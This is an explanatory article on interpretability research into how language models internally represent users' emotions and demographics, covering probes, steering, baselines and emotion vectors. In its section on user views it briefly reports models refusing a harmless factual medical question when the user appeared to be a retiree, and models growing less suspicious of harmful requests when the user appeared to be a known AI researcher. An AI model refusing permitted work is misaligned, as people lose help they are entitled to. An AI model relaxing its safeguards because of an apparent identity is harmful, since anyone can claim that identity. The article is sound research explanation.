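# How language models represent their users' emotions, and how the law treats it

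## What is a latent model of the user's emotional state?

A latent model of the user's emotional state is information about the user's apparent feelings contained in the numbers a language model computes as it processes a conversation. "Latent" means that the information may not show in the reply. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of these models, look for this information and test what it does. Lawmakers have written rules about machines that infer emotions, but it is unclear which of those rules apply to these internal numbers.

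Suppose a user types, "I've been unemployed for 18 months and just got an eviction notice." The message doesn't name an emotion, but most people would guess that the writer is desperate, or close to it, and answer accordingly. A chatbot's answer often seems to rest on the same guess.

### From message to reply

The software first cuts the message into tokens, which are words and fragments of words. This message comes to about fifteen. Each token becomes a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers that each change it a little. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines openly available models, including Qwen3.5-9B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. Fifteen tokens therefore produce close to two million numbers (15 × 32 × 4,096)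 before the model writes the first word of its reply.

What a layer does is fairly simple to write down. For the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the update in two steps:

h′ = h + Attention(h), then h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the activations entering the layer. The attention step moves information between tokens, so the list for "notice" can include information from "eviction" and "unemployed". The MLP step, a small network, processes each token's list separately. Both steps add to the existing lists, so information from an early layer can remain in a late one.

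In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The activations at "unemployed" are therefore the same whether the message goes on to mention an eviction notice or a job offer. Any representation of this writer's distress builds up as the message proceeds, and it can reflect the whole message only at the last token or later.

The effect of earlier context also varies by layer. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. In one test, a user described a marriage as either really hard or really good lately, then announced an anniversary party in words that were the same in both versions. In early layers, the two versions differed at the changed word and hardly at all afterwards. In late layers, the difference continued through the party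 sentence and was pronounced at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. So by the late layers, the numbers at a cheerful word like "party" depend on what the user disclosed earlier.

To begin the reply, the model converts its last list of numbers into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next. The resulting reply may express sympathy, list tenants' advice services, or do both, though no step in the process is labelled "detect emotion".

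### Why predicting text brings feelings in

Before developers turn a model into a chatbot, they train it on a huge amount of text, nearly all of it written by people and much of it about people. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that representing emotions helps with this task, because a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one.

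An invented example shows how much inferring a writer's emotional state can improve prediction. Suppose that after the eviction sentence, a desperate writer continues with "I don't know what to do" one time in five, and a matter-of-fact writer one time in fifty. A predictor that treats the two kinds of writer as equally likely gives this continuation a probability of 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 11%. A predictor that infers from earlier wording that the writer is 90% likely to be desperate gives it 18.2%. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so when the desperate writer continues this way, the penalty drops from 2.21 to 1.70. Over billions of sentences, training keeps whatever internal computation distinguishes the two writers, without anyone having to program it.

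That argument is plausible, but it only concerns incentives. Balcells and colleagues tested the general mechanism in a setting where the right answer is known exactly. They used 40 hidden Markov models, which are small machines that emit letters according to a hidden internal state. Predicting the next letter as well as possible requires a running estimate of that state. The researchers fed sequences of 20,000 letters to six open language models, none trained for the task, and recovered the correct running estimate from the activations, with a fit (R²) of 0.83 to 0.99 at the best layer. When they overwrote that part of the activations with an unrelated estimate, the predictions got much worse.

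The models' predictions alone would not have shown this, because Qwen3.5-9B was typically about as accurate as a crude predictor that looks only at the last three to five letters. Similarly, a chatbot's kind reply to a mention of eviction is weak evidence that it models the user's feelings. "Eviction notice" and "I'm sorry" appear close together in a great deal of text, so a shallow association could be enough to produce the reply. A person facing eviction is also far more complex than a letter machine with three states. The experiment makes it plausible that prediction produces estimates of hidden causes, but it doesn't establish whether a given model keeps such an estimate of a given user's feelings.

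### Reading an activation and changing one

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) reported the first well-known case of a language model learning to represent an emotional quality without being trained to do so. The researchers trained a model solely to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, in 82 million Amazon reviews. The model summarised the text it had processed so far in 4,096 numbers. They fitted a simple classifier to those numbers and found that one of them tracked whether a review was favourable. A cut-off on that number alone sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096. The team was very surprised, according to OpenAI's plain-language account, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017).

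Researchers now call this kind of classifier a probe. To build one for distress, someone collects messages that people have labelled as distressed or not, runs them through the model, and saves the activations from one layer. They then fit a weight to each number in the activations so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. The score is w·h + b, where h is the activation, w the fitted weights and b a constant. Fitting the probe does not change the model. If the probe works on messages it was not fitted to, the activations contain information that correlates with distress.

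Radford and colleagues also controlled the model's writing by fixing the sentiment number. A positive value produced mostly glowing reviews, and a negative value produced mostly sour ones. This is an early form of steering. Current work usually adds a direction v to the activations h instead of fixing one number: h̃ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. The direction might be the average activation on distressed messages minus the average on calm ones. If adding it changes the output in the expected way, and adding a random direction of equal size does not, the direction has a causal influence on the output.

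In a later study, *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment neuron's value and retrained the classifier on the remaining values. Accuracy went from 91.76% to 91.87% on one standard test and from 92.28% to 91.77% on the film reviews. A hundred randomly chosen values usually beat the sentiment neuron alone. Information about sentiment was therefore spread across many units. This is consistent with the steering result, since Donnelly and Roegiest tested where a classifier could find sentiment, while Radford and colleagues tested what changed the generated text. But finding one unit that encodes sentiment is little evidence of how much of that information would remain without it.

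### Readable is not the same as used

A successful probe is evidence that a property can be read from a model's activations, but it doesn't show that the model uses the property to produce its answer. Barez and colleagues give two reasons why it might not. An activation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely correlates with the property, as the word "eviction" correlates with distress. Because activations contain thousands of numbers, a flexible enough probe can even fit noise, so careful studies train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and report how much better the real one performs.

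Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap for truthfulness rather than emotion. They took an existing probe for true and false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split the model's activations into thousands of component features. They ranked the features twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's own True/False answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Deleting features that ranked high on both changed the model's answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting comparable sets that only the probe relied on changed about 6% of answers, and deleting random sets changed about 1%.

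The other standard test, which follows the pattern set by *Amnesic Probing* (2020), is to erase the property from the activations and measure how much worse the model does at its main task. A large drop suggests that the model was relying on the property. No drop is harder to interpret because the model may have used another copy of the property, as with the sentiment neuron.

Steering has a weakness too, since it seldom changes only one thing. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) steered what models assume about their users, for instance lowering the user's inferred income so that travel suggestions became cheaper. In Llama-3.1-8B, their method flipped the targeted assumption 78% of the time, but it also flipped untargeted assumptions 37% of the time on average. This is decent evidence that the method influences the targeted assumption,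 but rather poor evidence that it can do so without changing others.

For the eviction message, a probe that fires at "notice" would show that distress is readable at that word. To show that the reply depends on it, a researcher would have to turn down the distress direction without changing the message, and find that this makes the reply brisker while a random change of the same size does not.

### Five things that are easy to confuse

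Much of the disagreement about whether a chatbot "infers emotions" arises because people are talking about different things. The eviction message produces at least five of these.

1. The words on the page. These are the twelve words the user typed. A housing officer could see distress in them, and so could a crude filter that searches for "eviction". Words can also masquerade as something deeper. In a 2024 talk, Viegas (2024) took the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", on which a probe for social class predicts a wealthy user, and asked whether the probe had captured an attribute of the user or merely of the user's words.

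2. The internal representation. This is whatever the activations hold about the writer's apparent state as the model processes those words. It can be wrong. The writer might be a novelist trying out a line, or might feel numb, or relieved that the wait is over. Holmov and colleagues stress that the object of study is who the model takes the user to be, which need not match who the user is, and an error of this kind can shape the reply as much as a correct reading would.

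3. The label the model gives when asked. Someone adds "How is this user feeling?" and the model answers "desperate". That answer is output, produced for a request, and it may leave out a good deal. In 2024 researchers showed GPT-3.5-turbo about 300 words at a time from old dating profiles and asked about the authors. It named the author's gender correctly 86% of the time, education 79% and ethnicity 82%, all well above what the population averages would give. On sexual orientation it did worse than the averages. The essay *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* argues that such tests give only a loose lower bound, because a model may fail to put into words what its activations contain, and because nobody may think to ask the right question.

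4. The stored profile. The chatbot's memory feature saves a note, "facing eviction, seems distressed", or an analytics tool writes a distress score into a log. The note has an account attached to it, staff may be able to read it, and it can colour a conversation months later. Activations usually disappear once the reply is finished. A saved transcript is an awkward middle case, since anyone who keeps both the text and the model can compute the activations again.

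5. The emotion-like state behind the model's own reply. Sofroniew and colleagues found that directions for emotion concepts also shape what the model writes, and they say explicitly that this does not imply the model feels anything. In eight conversations where the user's mood and the fitting reply differed, the direction for "loving" rose between the end of the user's message and the colon before the answer. Readings at that colon also predicted the emotional tone of the answer better than readings at the end of the user's message did (correlations of 0.87 and 0.59).

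The internal representation and the state behind the reply are the hardest pair to distinguish, as the eviction message shows. Sofroniew and colleagues included a longer version of it among twelve messages that suggest an emotion without naming it. The direction for the suggested emotion, which was "desperate" for the eviction message, generally responded. But they took the reading at the colon, where the model is already preparing its answer, and "loving" was active there for all twelve messages. A reading from that position alone mixes what the model has inferred about the user with what it is about to express.

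Only the internal representation is a latent model of the user's emotional state. The law has reasons to treat the five differently. The words are data the user chose to provide. The stored profile is a record about a person, which that person may be able to ask to see, correct or delete. A label produced on request is an explicit inference, and the party who requested it can be identified. The state behind the reply is not information about the user, though its effects on the user may still be relevant to a rule on manipulation. The internal representation is the hardest to classify. It arises without anyone requesting it and is often discarded without being read, while a definition like the EU AI Act's depends on what a system is for and whether it works from biometric data such as a face or a voice.

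## Do language models represent who the user is?

Researchers developed most methods for detecting how a model represents its user by studying stable attributes such as age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. These are easier to study than feelings because they don't change from message to message and a researcher can check them by asking the person. The evidence that models represent these attributes is still weaker than it looked in 2024, and the main reason also applies to emotions.

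### The 2024 dashboard

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a chatbot that shows users what the model has apparently inferred about them. They used Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, because they needed access to its activations. They also needed conversations labelled with facts about the user, but no suitable collection was available, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write about 13,900. They assigned the imaginary user an attribute, such as male, and told the model to make the conversation reflect it. To check the labels, they had GPT-4 guess the attribute from the conversations. Its guesses matched the assigned label 93% of the time for gender, 95% for socioeconomic status and 88% for age. There is no figure for education because GPT-4 couldn't decide on a level unless the user had stated it.

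The team trained two kinds of probe. For the reading probes, they added a sentence like "I think the gender of this user is" after the user's last message and took the activation at the end of that sentence. For the control probes, they took the activation at the end of the user's message, with nothing added, where the model is about to start an ordinary answer. On held-out conversations, the reading probes were right 94% to 98% of the time and the control probes 91% to 96%. The control probes' scores are arguably more interesting, because the added sentence calls for the attribute as its next word, so the model may work it out there when it otherwise wouldn't.

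Chen and colleagues then steered the model along the probes' directions. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might vary with it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, steered toward a different group each time, and GPT-4 tried to match the answers to the groups. Guessing would get half of them right. With directions from the control probes, GPT-4 matched all 30 pairs for age and for education, 29 for socioeconomic status and 28 for gender. With directions from the reading probes, it matched 24 to 28. The reading probes were slightly better at reading an attribute but worse at changing the answers, which again shows a difference between what can be read from a model and what the model uses.

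Some of the changes affected the information the chatbot gave, not only its tone. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the unsteered chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. When steered toward low socioeconomic status, it said no direct flights were available.

### Showing people the model's view of them

Nineteen people tried the dashboard while asking a chatbot for a party outfit, a trip itinerary and an exercise plan. The dashboard displayed the four inferred attributes beside the chat, each with a confidence level. In one condition, participants could also set an attribute themselves and regenerate the answer.

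After six turns, the display was right 78% of the time, averaged over age, gender and education. Every participant had a degree, only two were over 35, and 11 of the 19 were women, so a display that always showed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right 86% of the time (49 of 57), assuming that nobody was over 64. The comparison is a bit unfair to the probes, because the fixed answer was chosen after seeing who took part, but a sample this uniform can't show much about accuracy. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was lower for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%).

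Eight participants were surprised that the model had a representation of them at all, or that it was so accurate. Five found it uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy, some of them about targeted advertising. Yet participants strongly wanted to see the display (6.11 out of 7 on average) and to have the controls (6.00). One said of the model's representation, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it" than have it stay invisible.

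Participants also used the controls to test how the model treated different users. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, set socioeconomic status towards low, and got eight days. Three noticed more detailed answers with gender set to male. One of the women was sad to find that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile". These reports are anecdotal, and the participants knew how the controls were set. But Chen and colleagues also saw an informative kind of mistake several times, in which the dashboard was wrong about the user but still fitted the model's behaviour. For example, a man kept getting dresses when he asked about outfits, and the dashboard identified him as a woman.

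### Stereotypes against stated identity

A chatbot told to write a conversation that "reflects" a woman will probably use stereotypes, and a probe trained on the result may learn those stereotypes. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) separated stereotypes from what users say about themselves. They filled templates to make 14,000 conversations covering 13 demographic groups. The user opens either by naming a group ("Hello I am a 16-year-old") or without revealing one, then makes six rounds of small requests about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The items are either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypical of some group, such as miso soup.

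The researchers trained their probes only on the introductions, using the same kind of added sentence as the dashboard study and an extra class for "no information". The training data therefore included none of the stereotypical items. When users had not named a group, these items changed the probes' readings substantially. Gemma 2 9B's probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian items, compared with 7.4% of neutral ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

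Direct questions would not have revealed this. When asked a question such as "What is my race?", no model named the stereotyped group more than 2% of the time. An indirect request revealed more. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, Llama was asked for a story about a festival "from my culture" and wrote one with Korean street food and K-pop.

Models identify users more accurately when users state their identity, but not reliably. When the introduction named one group and the later items suggested another, Llama's probe still predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. The later items affected Gemma more. For users who had said they were white or non-binary, and for users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, its probe favoured the group the later items suggested (56.4% to 74.2%) over the stated one (23.9% to 39.3%).

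As a remedy, the team steered each model toward the identity the user had stated, which worked well. By the end of the conversation, the stated group was the most likely completion of the added sentence in more than 77% of cases, and in every case for many groups. Steering too strongly produced answers that consisted only of the group's name. Removing an assumption seems to be harder than replacing one. For users who had stated nothing, the team steered toward "no information", but this mostly failed, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

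The individual percentages may be unreliable. The probes were perfect on one-line introductions, but in neutral conversations, where the correct reading is "no information", the Llama and Gemma probes drifted towards "child" for age, and Gemma's other readings grew more random. The difference between stereotypical and neutral conversations is more reliable than either figure alone.

### How far the words alone go

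The strongest objection to the dashboard's probes is that a classifier with no language model in it does about as well. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe score means little until it has two reference points. The floor is the score that some simple description of the input already achieves. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, the only range in which a probe can show that the model computed something more. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

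U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A negative U means the probe predicts the target worse than the simple description does, a U of 0 means it predicts equally well, and a U of 1 means it predicts as well as the full input allows. For a numerical target T and a simple description O, the floor is the share of variance that O can explain, 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T), and the ceiling is the same expression with the full input in place of O. For categories such as gender, Garg uses accuracy instead of explained variance.

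The simple description of the dashboard's conversations consists of the frequencies of words, word pairs and strings of two to four characters. Garg trained a linear classifier on these frequencies and compared it with the published probes.

| Attribute | Floor, from words alone (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe | U, reading probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
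| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | −0.24 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.14 |

The reading probe looks best on gender. Nobody knows the true ceiling, so Garg sets it to 1, which leaves a headroom of 1 − 0.92 = 0.08 above the floor. The probe beats the floor by 0.94 − 0.92 = 0.02, so U is 0.02 / 0.08, or 0.25 (0.27 before rounding). But the floor is itself an estimate. If it were really 0.89, U would be 0.45, and if it were 0.94, U would be zero. The two-point lead amounts to about ten of the 480 conversations that Chen and colleagues used for validation. Garg therefore puts more weight on the plain comparison, in which every reading probe falls within the floor's interval and every control probe falls below the floor.

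The age result is also odd, because the word classifier matched the assigned label 98% of the time, while GPT-4 matched it 88% of the time on the same kind of conversation. GPT-4 mostly confused neighbouring age groups, and the classifier had thousands of labelled examples to learn from, but letter frequencies still seem unlikely to be a better guide to a person's age than reading what they wrote. The classifier more likely learned patterns in the writing of the models that generated the conversations. Garg found some evidence for this. When the classifier was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's, its score dropped to 0.88 for age, 0.90 for socioeconomic status and 0.76 for gender.

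Chen and colleagues found that their probes generally improved in deeper layers, which they took as a sign that the probes weren't just picking up the raw text. But if word frequencies alone can match the probes' score, the deeper layers may only be putting the same clues into a form that is easier for a probe to use.

None of this shows that Llama-2-Chat lacks a model of its user, and Garg says so. The role-played users wrote their attributes into the conversation, so a probe could score 0.97 whether the model had an excellent picture of its user or none. Some probes do exceed the floor. The spelling of place names explains 61% of the variance in where places are in the world, while a probe on Llama-2-70B explains 91%, for a U of 0.77. The extra must come from what the model learned about geography in training, since a classifier can't infer much about where Ouagadougou is from the spelling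 of other towns.

By the same reasoning, the templated conversations of Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández are better evidence than the dashboard's. A word counter trained on one-line introductions cannot learn that miso soup suggests Asia, so the floor for these conversations ought to be low, although Garg did not compute it. The probe must therefore have picked up largely on associations the model already had. It is less clear whether the model attaches those associations to the user. The added sentence prompts the model for the user's race at exactly the point where the probe reads, so a high reading may reflect a guess made only in response to that sentence. The Korean street food in Llama's story is harder to dismiss this way, because the added sentence was absent.

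### Does steering answer the objection?

Steering tests whether the model's answers depend on a direction in its activations, which a word count can't test. The floor doesn't affect the dashboard results, and they are good evidence of this dependence because GPT-4 matched at least 28 of 30 pairs for every attribute.

These results are weaker evidence about what the direction represents. The team fitted the "female" direction to chatbot-written conversations full of things the chatbot associates with women. Adding it might change how the model represents the user, or it might just push the answer toward those topics, whoever is asking. GPT-4 would match the hairstyles to the groups either way. The Hawaii answer fits the topic explanation less well, since denying that a flight exists isn't a change of subject, but it is only one example. More generally, adding a direction shows how the model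 responds to an artificial increase in it, and the model may work differently in an ordinary conversation.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, studied a case closer to the ordinary one. They wrote matched conversations that differ only in whether the user gives cues, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, that people associate with a race, gender or age. Each conversation ends with a request for five films. For each pair, they measured how much the cues changed the activations and how much they changed the recommendations. Across the 50 pairs in a condition, the correlation between these two changes was as high as 0.87. It was weak for cues associated with white users, which didn't shift the recommendations of any of the five models.

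Yan and colleagues also subtracted the direction that the cues produced. In one test on Qwen3-8B, this cut the share of race-associated films by 0.128, or about two-thirds of a film in a list of five. Subtracting a random direction changed the share by only 0.001, and this control makes the result a stronger reply to Garg than the dashboard's. However, the researchers had to subtract five times the amount needed to remove the component exactly, which reverses the component and makes it four times as large. The targeted content also fell significantly in only 7 of the 18 settings that they scored this way. They concede that a cue introduces its own topic, so the experiment can't separate a representation of the user's race from a representation of a topic such as Kwanzaa.

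*It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) gives some support to the topic explanation. Van Koevering and Field had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles, one with more of the features that linguists find more often in women's writing, such as hedges, tag questions and "we" instead of "I". In a further test, they added an instruction to sign off with a man's or a woman's name. A probe on Llama-3.2-3B could read the gender of the name with 71.7% accuracy and the style with 98.8%. The name was the clearest statement of gender, but it had virtually no effect on the answers. The style did affect them. Hedged requests drew less formal and generally simpler replies, and copying of the user's style explained only part of the difference. A model can therefore treat people differently because of their wording without representing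 who they are.

Tracing a model's computation neuron by neuron might eventually distinguish a representation of the user from a reaction to the topic. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes an early attempt. The model had to fill in the gender field of a Wikipedia-style infobox for a user who likes the gym and heavy weights, and the trace included neurons with gender-related descriptions. Because the task required the model to infer gender, the result doesn't show that it does so unprompted.

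The model's view of the user affects more than film lists. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, found that whether a model answers or refuses a harmful request depends significantly on its view of the user, and Holmov and colleagues report the same for the intent it infers. Models can also refuse harmless questions for this reason. *Who's Asking?* (2025), a separate study with almost the same title, describes a model that correctly answered a factual question about Parkinson's disease when it had no information about the user, but treated the question as a request for medical advice and refused when the user was a retiree.

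### Real conversations

Garg asks for data in which the wording doesn't give the attribute away. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) comes closest so far. It uses about 34,500 conversations between real people and chatbots, together with what those people said about themselves. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B narrowly beat the simple baselines in some later layers. Their best scores were around 70 out of 100 when choosing between two equally common groups, and around 40 with all the groups included. When asked to name each user's attributes, a much larger model, Kimi K2.6, did better than always guessing the most common group in only two of seven categories, gender and English proficiency. For education it scored 33.0, while always guessing the most common group scored 59.7.

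The effects on advice were small too. When the team added a question about what salary to ask for, the average recommendations for any two groups differed by at most $882.70. Recommendations in individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000, and the topic of the earlier conversation, such as a job search or travel, predicted the answers better than the user's demographics did.

These results make it doubtful that small models represent a stranger accurately after one conversation, but they don't rule out an inaccurate representation. The probes had to predict what users said about themselves, so they would do poorly on a model that represented every user as a young man. Holmov and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict the model's own multiple-choice answers about the user, an approach related to an earlier decoder from the research lab Transluce. On real conversations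 and jailbreak prompts, those probes reached an average F1 of 0.70 to 0.72 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms).

Holmov and colleagues also tried probes in the style of *Reading Between the Prompts*, which learn from cues that researchers plant in the text. These scored 0.98 or 0.99 on further planted cues but only 0.39 to 0.43 on the natural conversations. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that even among planted cues, different cues for the same group change a model's behaviour in different ways. A near-perfect probe score on constructed dialogues is therefore poor evidence of how the probe will perform in real conversations.

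Almost all of this work uses models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones most people talk to. The evidence for the largest models is mostly behavioural. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, point out that coding tools such as Claude Code put the user's email address into the model's context, and that models can identify some authors from their style alone. When the apparent user is a well-known AI researcher, models including Claude Sonnet 5 can become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests and report less confidence about their own behaviour. The effects vary between models and between individuals. Because an email address is a very explicit cue, this is better evidence that large models use an identity than that they infer one from ordinary conversation.

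When models have little information about the user, they appear to assume a default person. Kimi tended to guess that the user was male, aged 18 to 34 and a native English speaker. Holmov and colleagues averaged the user representations in each of their three models and decoded the result as a European man who was middle-income, apolitical, well-intentioned and in a neutral mood, though only the good intentions decoded with high confidence.

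## Do language models represent what the user feels?

An April 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations contain a good deal of information about what a user seems to feel. The researchers also looked for a part of the activations that tracks a person's mood throughout a conversation, but didn't find one. The study is mainly about the emotion-like states behind Claude's own behaviour, so its evidence about users is partly a by-product.

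### From stories to emotion vectors

The team began with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, they had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice. That makes about 205,000 stories. They told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the feeling through what the characters did, said and noticed in their bodies.

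The team then ran the stories back through the model and recorded the activations at each layer. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over all of its stories, starting at the 50th token of each story because the feeling should be apparent by then. Call this average u_e for emotion e. From it they subtracted the average across all the emotions:

v_e = u_e − (1/171) Σ u_k

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short fiction. Some irrelevant variation survives it. The team therefore also ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, about things like programming tasks and factual questions, and found the directions p₁, p₂ and so on along which those activations varied most. They took enough of these directions to account for half of the variation, and removed them from every emotion's vector:

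ṽ_e = v_e − Σ (v_e · p_i) p_i

Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of thousands. If the average for "desperate" is (5, 9) and the average for all emotions is (2, 7), subtracting the overall average leaves (3, 2). If the neutral dialogues differ from one another only in the second number, that number mostly reflects something other than emotion, and removing it leaves the emotion vector, (3, 0). To get a reading for "desperate" at a token in a new conversation, the researchers measure how far that token's activation points in the vector's direction. Most of their readings come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

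Because Claude wrote the stories, the vectors capture Claude's idea of each emotion, including its clichés. In the few samples the team published, nervous, desperate and guilty characters all wipe their hands on their jeans.

### Do the vectors respond to words or to meaning?

Stories written under a ban on the word "desperate" can still use other words associated with desperation. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how much such words convey about emotion without a language model, using static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear with. Barenholtz averaged the lists for the words in each story, which discards their order, and then built emotion directions with nearly the same method as the Anthropic team.

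On stories about new topics, these directions distinguished 12 emotions with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. (AUC is the chance that a random story about the emotion scores higher than a random story about another one, so guessing gives 0.5.) This is another text-only floor, like the word counts that matched the dashboard's probes for age and gender. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Barenholtz used 709 that a much smaller model wrote from the same prompt. The result is therefore a floor for the method and not for Claude, but there's no obvious reason why Claude's stories would avoid the problem.

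Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the main axes along which the 171 vectors differ. The first ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions (valence), and the second roughly from calm to intense ones (arousal). For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the two axes correlated with the ratings at 0.81 and 0.66. The team wasn't surprised, and expected that even a simple embedding of the emotion words might show something similar. The result is therefore a sanity check, and is little evidence of whether the model works out how anyone feels.

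A better test is to change only a number in the message. The team varied the dose in messages about taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and kept nearly everything else the same. In one pair of messages, the user reports feeling really great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and asks for help getting more. The larger dose is life-threatening. Early layers showed no clear difference at the digit that changed. In late layers, the reading for "terrified" was higher for the larger dose, and the difference was greatest just before the reply. Averaging scores from a fixed word list would give nearly the same result for both messages, so the model must have combined the number with the words around it.

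Negation gave a similar result. In early layers, the reading at the emotion word was similar for "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion. By late layers, it had dropped to nearly zero for the negated version.

The Tylenol test is good evidence that the vectors respond to meaning, but it fits poorly with the idea that they represent the user's feelings. The user feels great, while "terrified" describes the situation, or how someone who understood it might feel. The reading rose on the user's own words as well as before the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret it as the model's assessment of the situation, not the speaker's expressed emotion. Anyone who used the vector to gauge the user's mood would wrongly conclude that this user was frightened.

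### Whose emotion does a vector track?

Sofroniew and colleagues describe the vectors as local. At each token, the vectors reflect the emotion that matters most for processing the current text and predicting what comes next. In a user's message, this is usually the emotion the user expresses, while at the start of the reply it's the emotion that suits the reply.

The evidence includes eight conversations in which the user's mood differs from the mood that fits the reply. In one, the user has put an entire retirement fund into a new cryptocurrency, and Claude's answer opens with concern. The vector readings at the end of the user's message and at the colon before the reply had a correlation of only 0.11. Eight prompts is a small sample, and the team wrote them so that the two moods would differ, which makes a low correlation likely. Even so, the two readings should have been much more alike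 if the vectors had represented one overall mood for the conversation.

A longer transcript shows the same separation. An enthusiastic user writes a frantic message full of exclamation marks, and Claude answers warmly. The "happy" representation is active in both turns, but the "calm" representation is essentially inactive in the user's message and active in the reply.

This leaves open how Claude represents the user's emotion while it is answering. To find out, the team had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, giving each speaker a random emotion. For example, the person might be excited and the assistant melancholy. They then computed four sets of vectors, covering each speaker's emotion during their own turns and during the other speaker's turns.

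| | During the user's turn | During Claude's turn |
|---|---|---|
| The user's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Claude's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two present-speaker sets were very similar to each other, and so were the two other-speaker sets. But the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly orthogonal, meaning they point in unrelated directions. The model therefore represents "the person speaking is angry" and "the person I'm answering is angry" differently. Each set arranges the emotions in much the same pattern, with similar emotions close together. The original vectors from the stories resemble the present-speaker set.

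These representations don't depend on which speaker is human and which is an AI. When the team replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2", they got very similar vectors, and they found no significant representation specific to either role. So the directions they found for the user's feelings are the same ones Claude uses for any speaker, and which set applies depends on whose turn it is. A probe built from the stories should detect the user's emotion while the user is speaking, but during Claude's reply it would mostly detect the emotion of the reply.

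The other-speaker vectors don't cleanly measure the user's feelings during a reply either. In an appendix to the study, the team gave Claude the message "Hi, Claude." and steered its reply with one vector at a time. With the present-speaker vector for "afraid", Claude sounded afraid and asked for help. With the other-speaker vectors, it reacted to feelings that the message hadn't expressed. The vector for "afraid" made it tell the user, "You're safe." The one for "nervous" produced "Don't worry, I'm here to help", and the one for "angry" produced an apology.

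Some replies don't fit the pattern. When steered with the other-speaker vector for "surprised", Claude welcomed the user to a luxury car dealership. When steered with the one for "loving", it wrote about missing a woman who used to hold the speaker close. The team suggests this may be compassion, but that interpretation seems generous, and steering this strong evidently damages the text.

The geometry also suggests that these vectors mix the other person's emotion with a response to it. The other-speaker vector for "angry" is closest to the present-speaker vectors for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.36 (identical directions would score 1 and unrelated ones 0). For "nervous", the closest are "impatient", "grumpy" and "irritated", which would be poor responses to a nervous user. For "happy", they include "disgusted" and "horrified". Across all the emotions,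 more intense emotions in the other speaker tended to be paired with calmer ones in the present speaker (r = −0.47), while the valence of the two speakers' emotions was nearly uncorrelated (r = 0.07).

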